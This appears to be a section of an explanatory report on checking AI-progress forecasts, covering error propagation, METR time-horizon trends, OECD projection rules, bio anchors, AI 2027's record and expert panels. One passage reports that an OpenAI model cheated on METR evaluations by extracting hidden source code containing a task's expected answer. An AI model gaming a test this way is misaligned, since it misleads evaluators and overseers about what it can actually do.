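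This is a strong reason to trust a simulation of AI progress less than a climate model, but a weaker reason to reject every input without a physical basis. Moore's law held for decades, though it is not a law of physics. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared forecasting rules on data for 62 technologies. One rule assumed that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and another assumed that they do so with every doubling of cumulative production. Both did well, and the production rule did slightly better. They were hard to tell apart because production had usually grown exponentially.

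METR's trend in task length goes back to 2019. As a rule of thumb, a trend with no known end will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from late 2026, the overall trend would continue until around 2033, and the faster rate, which dates only from 2024, until about 2029. This is a crude guide, but it suggests that the long-run rate is a safer basis for a 2030 projection than the recent one.

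Inputs measured in physical units can also depend on judgement or human decisions. Developers disclose so little about training compute that even this input, which should be easy to count, is partly a matter of judgement. Compute also depends on investment, so projecting chips for 2030 requires projecting what investors will believe in 2028 and 2029.

How much error a judged input can cause depends on how wrong it could be and how sensitive the result is to it. Willingness to continue does badly on the tests, but a one-year pause delays a milestone by about a year at most, apart from any lasting loss of staff or investment. Current coding uplift has no independent unit, and the wide disagreement about it changes the date by two and a half years. In the AI Futures Model, the assumption about whether doublings get easier changes the date by two decades. That assumption can be contained in a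 single percentage whose effect looks small for the first few years, so someone judging a projection should look for that percentage before checking the chip forecast.

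## Stating the uncertainty and checking projections against results

A projection that multiplies several uncertain factors is usually more uncertain than any one of them. How much more depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Forecasters can already compare some of the early values and inputs of a projection for 2030 with what happened, though nobody can score the 2030 projection itself yet.

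### How errors combine

Factors that multiply turn into sums on a logarithmic scale, so it is convenient to count in doublings. If two factors have typical errors (standard deviations) of σ₁ and σ₂ doublings, the typical error of their product is

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If they are independent, ρ is zero and the variances σ₁² and σ₂² add. If they always move together, ρ is 1 and the errors themselves add. Errors can also offset each other, as when a forecaster credits too much of past progress to compute and too little to algorithms.

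Suppose the best AI system can do three-hour tasks today, and a forecaster projects the task length four years ahead. Compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms a little under threefold. For the step from effective compute to capability, the forecaster uses Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.45 doublings of task length per doubling of effective compute. The errors here are invented:

| Input | Central value | Typical error | Resulting error in task length |
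|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 doublings | 1 | 0.45 doublings |
| Algorithms | 6 doublings | 2 | 0.9 doublings |
| Capability mapping | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.4 doublings |

The central projection is 14 × 0.45 = 6.3 doublings, or about 236 hours. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(0.45² + 0.9² + 1.4²) = 1.7 doublings. A range of two standard deviations either way, which would contain the result about 95% of the time, is about 22 to 2,600 hours. If the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to 2.75 doublings, and the range is about 5 to 10,700 hours.

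When the errors are independent, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. Knowing 2030 compute exactly would narrow the first range only from a factor of 11 either way to a factor of 10. The mapping matters most because its error applies to all 14 doublings of effective compute, so the error grows the further ahead the projection goes.

An error in a growth rate also affects every year of a projection. If a forecaster underestimates algorithmic progress by half a doubling a year, the error after four years is two doublings. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would typically add up to only one doubling, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of time. Forecasters who draw a new random growth rate for every simulated year can therefore make a long projection look much more certain than it is.

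### What a simulation can't show

For longer chains, forecasters usually use a computer to draw thousands of values for each input and run the formula on each set. This works well even when inputs are correlated or their ranges are lopsided. But in the example above, every run would be based on the assumption that each doubling of effective compute brings the same gain, so more runs would estimate the consequences of that assumption more precisely without testing it.

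The AI 2027 model had this problem with its fixed 10% reduction per doubling. One remedy is to run several formulas and weight them. The total variance is the weighted average of the variances within each formula plus the variance between their central values. For example, the OECD's constant rule gives 8.4 doublings by July 2030 and its slowing rule gives 4.8. With equal weights and a typical error of 1.7 doublings within each, the combined typical error is about 2.5 doublings. This figure still leaves out the uncertainty from formulas that nobody thought of.

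Past data is of limited help in choosing between formulas. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and tiny differences in the data can greatly change the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

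### The range between scenarios

The OECD's four rules give task lengths from 52 minutes to more than a month in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues chose the rules to represent different kinds of future, so this range is not an estimate of where the result will probably fall. A fifth, more extreme rule would widen it without any new evidence, and dropping the highest or lowest rule would narrow it.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value 95 times in 100. Scenario authors have no such procedure. GO-Science's experts voted for scenarios that were diverse and interesting. That is sensible for testing policies, but it means the spread of the scenarios partly reflects what the experts found interesting.

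The range can also be too narrow, because scenarios often share assumptions. All four OECD rules start from the same 26 minutes and take seven months for the first doubling. If either number is wrong, all four projections are wrong in the same direction.

### The OECD rules after nine months

The formulas for the four rules also give values for dates before 2030. Nine months after August 2025, they lead to these task lengths at 80% success:

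| Rule | May 2026 |
|---|---|
| One more doubling, then a stall | 52 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 62 minutes |
| Constant doubling time | 63 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 64 minutes |

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026. The model's task length at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, though Naam gives 4 hours. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the accelerating rule's projection. Task length had doubled 2.8 times in nine months, compared with 1.3 times under the constant rule.

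The last three rules were only two minutes apart, so no measurement at that date could have distinguished them. A forecaster who saw a result of 63 minutes in May 2026 would have had no reason to prefer "continues" to "accelerates". METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, at 50% success, spans a factor of 11. The constant rule doesn't differ from the slowing one by a factor of two until December 2027, or from the accelerating one until February 2028.

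The actual result exceeded all of these projections, but that doesn't show that progress follows the accelerating rule. The projections were too low because the rules shared a first doubling time that was too long. A constant doubling time of 109 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 on its original tasks, would have given about two and a half hours, which is much closer to the actual result and doesn't assume any acceleration.

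Part of the miss comes from METR replacing its task collection with a larger one in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that this raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and the one for Opus 4.5 by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If GPT-5's 80% figure also rose by 55%, the OECD rules should have started from 40 minutes, and the constant rule would have given 98 minutes for May 2026. Mythos Preview's result would still be almost twice that.

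When METR changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised yearly growth in task length from tenfold to seventeenfold. Over four years, the two rates produce task lengths that differ by a factor of eight. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new rate lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap substantially.

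The 80% figure isn't fully separate evidence from the 50% figure either. METR explains that both come from one curve with two parameters, which can't fit high and low success rates independently. Improvement on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% figure, because it flattens the fitted curve.

The OECD paper gives two 50% figures for GPT-5. The 217 minutes is probably a slip, because METR originally estimated 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The four rules don't use either figure.

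Later measurements are harder to compare with the rules. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, depended heavily on whether runs with cheating counted as successes, failures or no result at all. The model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

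In November 2026, METR's next update reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, at an unstated success rate. If that figure is for 50% success, and its ratio to the 80% figure is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% figure would be seven or eight hours. The OECD's last three rules projected only 97, 115 and 127 minutes by then. The gap is therefore still growing for the kind of tasks METR uses.

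### Biological anchors

A 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, has a longer record. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person and when developers could afford it. She based the compute estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors", such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The most extreme anchor was the amount of computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. A weighted average of the anchors put human-level AI around the 2050s.

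Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks at why that date now seems late. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Crox was grading a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, but most of his criticisms apply to Cotra's model as well. The compute values in this table follow from the other two rows by division:

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Later estimate | Miss per year |
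|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 0.4 doublings |
| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.2 doublings |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | 1.6 doublings |

Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and chip prices, which can be measured directly, but they left out longer training runs. About three quarters of the total error came from algorithms, the input that has no independent unit of measurement. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, about the distance in Cotra's model, takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

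Cotra took her estimate mainly from the AlexNet study of image recognition, which found a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She then chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for human-level AI. Even the study's figure would have been far too low. She had openly written that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones and expected many readers to change it, but this didn't make the published date more accurate.

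The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, when it should have used distributions that could change over time. A realistic spread for algorithmic efficiency alone would probably have made the model's probability of early dates much higher.

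A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects instead that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion, and that with a better figure for algorithms she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had little room to adjust that figure because only one suitable study existed at the time. The commenter answered that she had room elsewhere, since she later shortened her forecast through about five other changes. Nobody can settle this from the finished report, but a dated record of the inputs from before she ran the model would have helped.

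This retrospective compares one set of estimates with another. The later figure for algorithms is uncertain. Human-level AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so a date in the 2050s has not been proved wrong, though it is implausible by current opinion. The anchors, the strangest part of the forecast, remain untested.

### AI 2027 was too fast, then perhaps too slow

AI 2027 made more specific claims about the near future, so people could begin checking it within months. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's result for GPT-5, a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, compared with 20 minutes for the best earlier models. Someone replied that this was strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Another reader pointed out that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, but the best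 score so far was 75%.

Both comparisons were fair, but they support different conclusions. SWE-bench scores had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario came out, roughly half the predicted gain. Task length grew at about 70% of the predicted pace, with Mythos Preview coming close to four hours in May 2026, about 13 months after publication instead of the predicted nine.

The AI Futures Project's grading gives a similar figure. The project first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. Events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around May 2029 at 65%, or in late 2028 at 75%. These dates assume that the pace stays the same, which is doubtful for a scenario built on acceleration. The project was also grading its own work, though it did find that progress was slower than its scenario predicted.

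In November 2026, METR reported that development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* places this several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027. The report surprised some forecasters who take fast progress seriously, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to provide a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

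That is a big change for a forecaster whose group had recently graded its scenario as too fast, and the public evidence for it is thin. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published part can also be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index with other trend lines. A jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well, whereas METR estimates 1.9 times. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the lower factor would mean about 25. By July 2030, the two rates would put the index about 15 points apart. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point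 gain on Epoch AI's index doubles the 80% time horizon. If Anthropic's index has similar units, the two readings lead to task lengths that differ eightfold.

### Results from real work

A projection can be too low for benchmark tasks yet too high for the work they are meant to represent. Naam used company data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the capability index through METR's scale are 33 and 41 times higher. The projection in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high.

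Some of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, presumably because real work is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its capability index.

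Naam also argues that real task lengths are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates by task length:

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. For some success rate between 23 and 35%, the length of task agents could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as under the OECD's constant rule. The length they can complete 80% of the time can grow more slowly if they keep failing some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. A company's task mix may also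 change as its staff give agents harder work.

A forecaster interested in real research should probably lower the starting level a lot and the growth rate much less. With a doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold gap in the starting level delays a milestone by about three years.

### Expert panels

Panel forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Hobbs and colleagues record that AI systems performed at gold-medal level in 2025.

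One event with a probability of 8.6% proves little, because such events should happen about one time in twelve. But the institute's 2026 work with a newer expert panel offers similar evidence. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam's data are a reason not to extend that finding from benchmarks to real work without further evidence.

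Forecasts from large surveys have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. Neither date can be checked yet, but a shift that large suggests that the first survey's median deserved little confidence.

The RAND review also finds that the field lacks both resolved forecasts, which would show how far to trust a method, and independent validation of influential models. For example, Crox scored Davidson's inputs because the outcome is still open, and the AI 2027 team graded its own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that validators be independent of the organisations whose future they forecast.

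### What the UK kept

The Government Office for Science didn't grade its first scenarios when it replaced them in 2026, since it had never offered them as predictions. It kept the five uncertainties, with some regrouping, but rewrote all the evidence behind them. The original low outcome for capability was already out of date, four years before the scenarios' target year.

The structure of Cotra's forecast also held up better than its numbers. Aging was a bigger problem for the UK's first set of scenarios, which GO-Science wrote in 2023 but didn't publish until April 2025, when their picture of AI was already about two years old. The new edition is meant to last longer by describing outcomes for 2030, such as where people will still have an advantage, and leaving out the progress of individual models.

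### A procedure for review

A forecaster should save a dated copy of the projection before anyone knows the results, with the inputs listed separately from the final figure. For each input, the copy needs a central value, a range, the source and the date on which the forecaster chose it. It should also fix how to measure the result:

| Stage | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
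| Compute | Operations in the largest run, chip stock, power | Chip sales and data-centre capacity |
| Algorithms | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result | New training experiments with old and new methods |
| Overall capability | Score, test version and treatment of cheating | The same models on the old and new versions |
| Milestone | Success rate, cost limit and type of work | New, unpublished tasks |

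Whether a projection came true can depend on which AI systems count. METR warns that its tracker isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and companies have stronger systems that they haven't released. A projection about public models shouldn't count as correct when only an internal model has reached the milestone.

At the review, the forecaster scores each stage in doublings:

miss = log₂(actual / projected)

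Rerunning the projection with the actual inputs then shows how much of the error came from the inputs and how much from the mapping. In the worked example, suppose compute grew by 7 doublings instead of the projected 8, and algorithms by 8 instead of 6. The mapping would turn these 15 doublings into 6.75 doublings of task length. If the actual gain was 5, the original projection of 6.3 was 1.3 doublings too high. The input errors lowered it by 0.45, and the mapping error raised it by 1.75. Someone who checked only the final figure would therefore underestimate the mapping error.

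Probabilities need a score as well. A common one is the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. For the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. Such scores are informative only over many questions. Twenty forecasts from one model provide less evidence than twenty independent ones, because a single wrong growth rate can make them all wrong.

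The saved copy should also include a condition for dropping each scenario. A slow scenario could be dropped if models from two developers, on the same version of the test, have 95% intervals entirely above the level the scenario reaches in its target year. Fast scenarios need a condition too, or revisions will only go upwards. For example, the OECD's accelerating rule implies a doubling time of about four months by early 2028, so a measured doubling time still clearly above six months then would be a good reason to drop that rule.

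A scenario can still be plausible after results rule out its numbers. The OECD's stalling rule levels off at 52 minutes, but Mythos Preview has already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, so the 52-minute figure is no longer usable for 2030. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and a new version of the scenario should start from that higher level.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for planners as well as forecasters. For example, they suggest that governments revise plans that assume slow progress once an AI system completes several-week software projects on its own. If GPT-6 Astra really can complete tasks a working week long and task length doubles every 3.6 months, the measured time horizon would reach two weeks around March 2027 and four weeks by about midyear. Governments that want to use this trigger would have to decide soon what success rate it requires and whether benchmark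 tasks count as projects.
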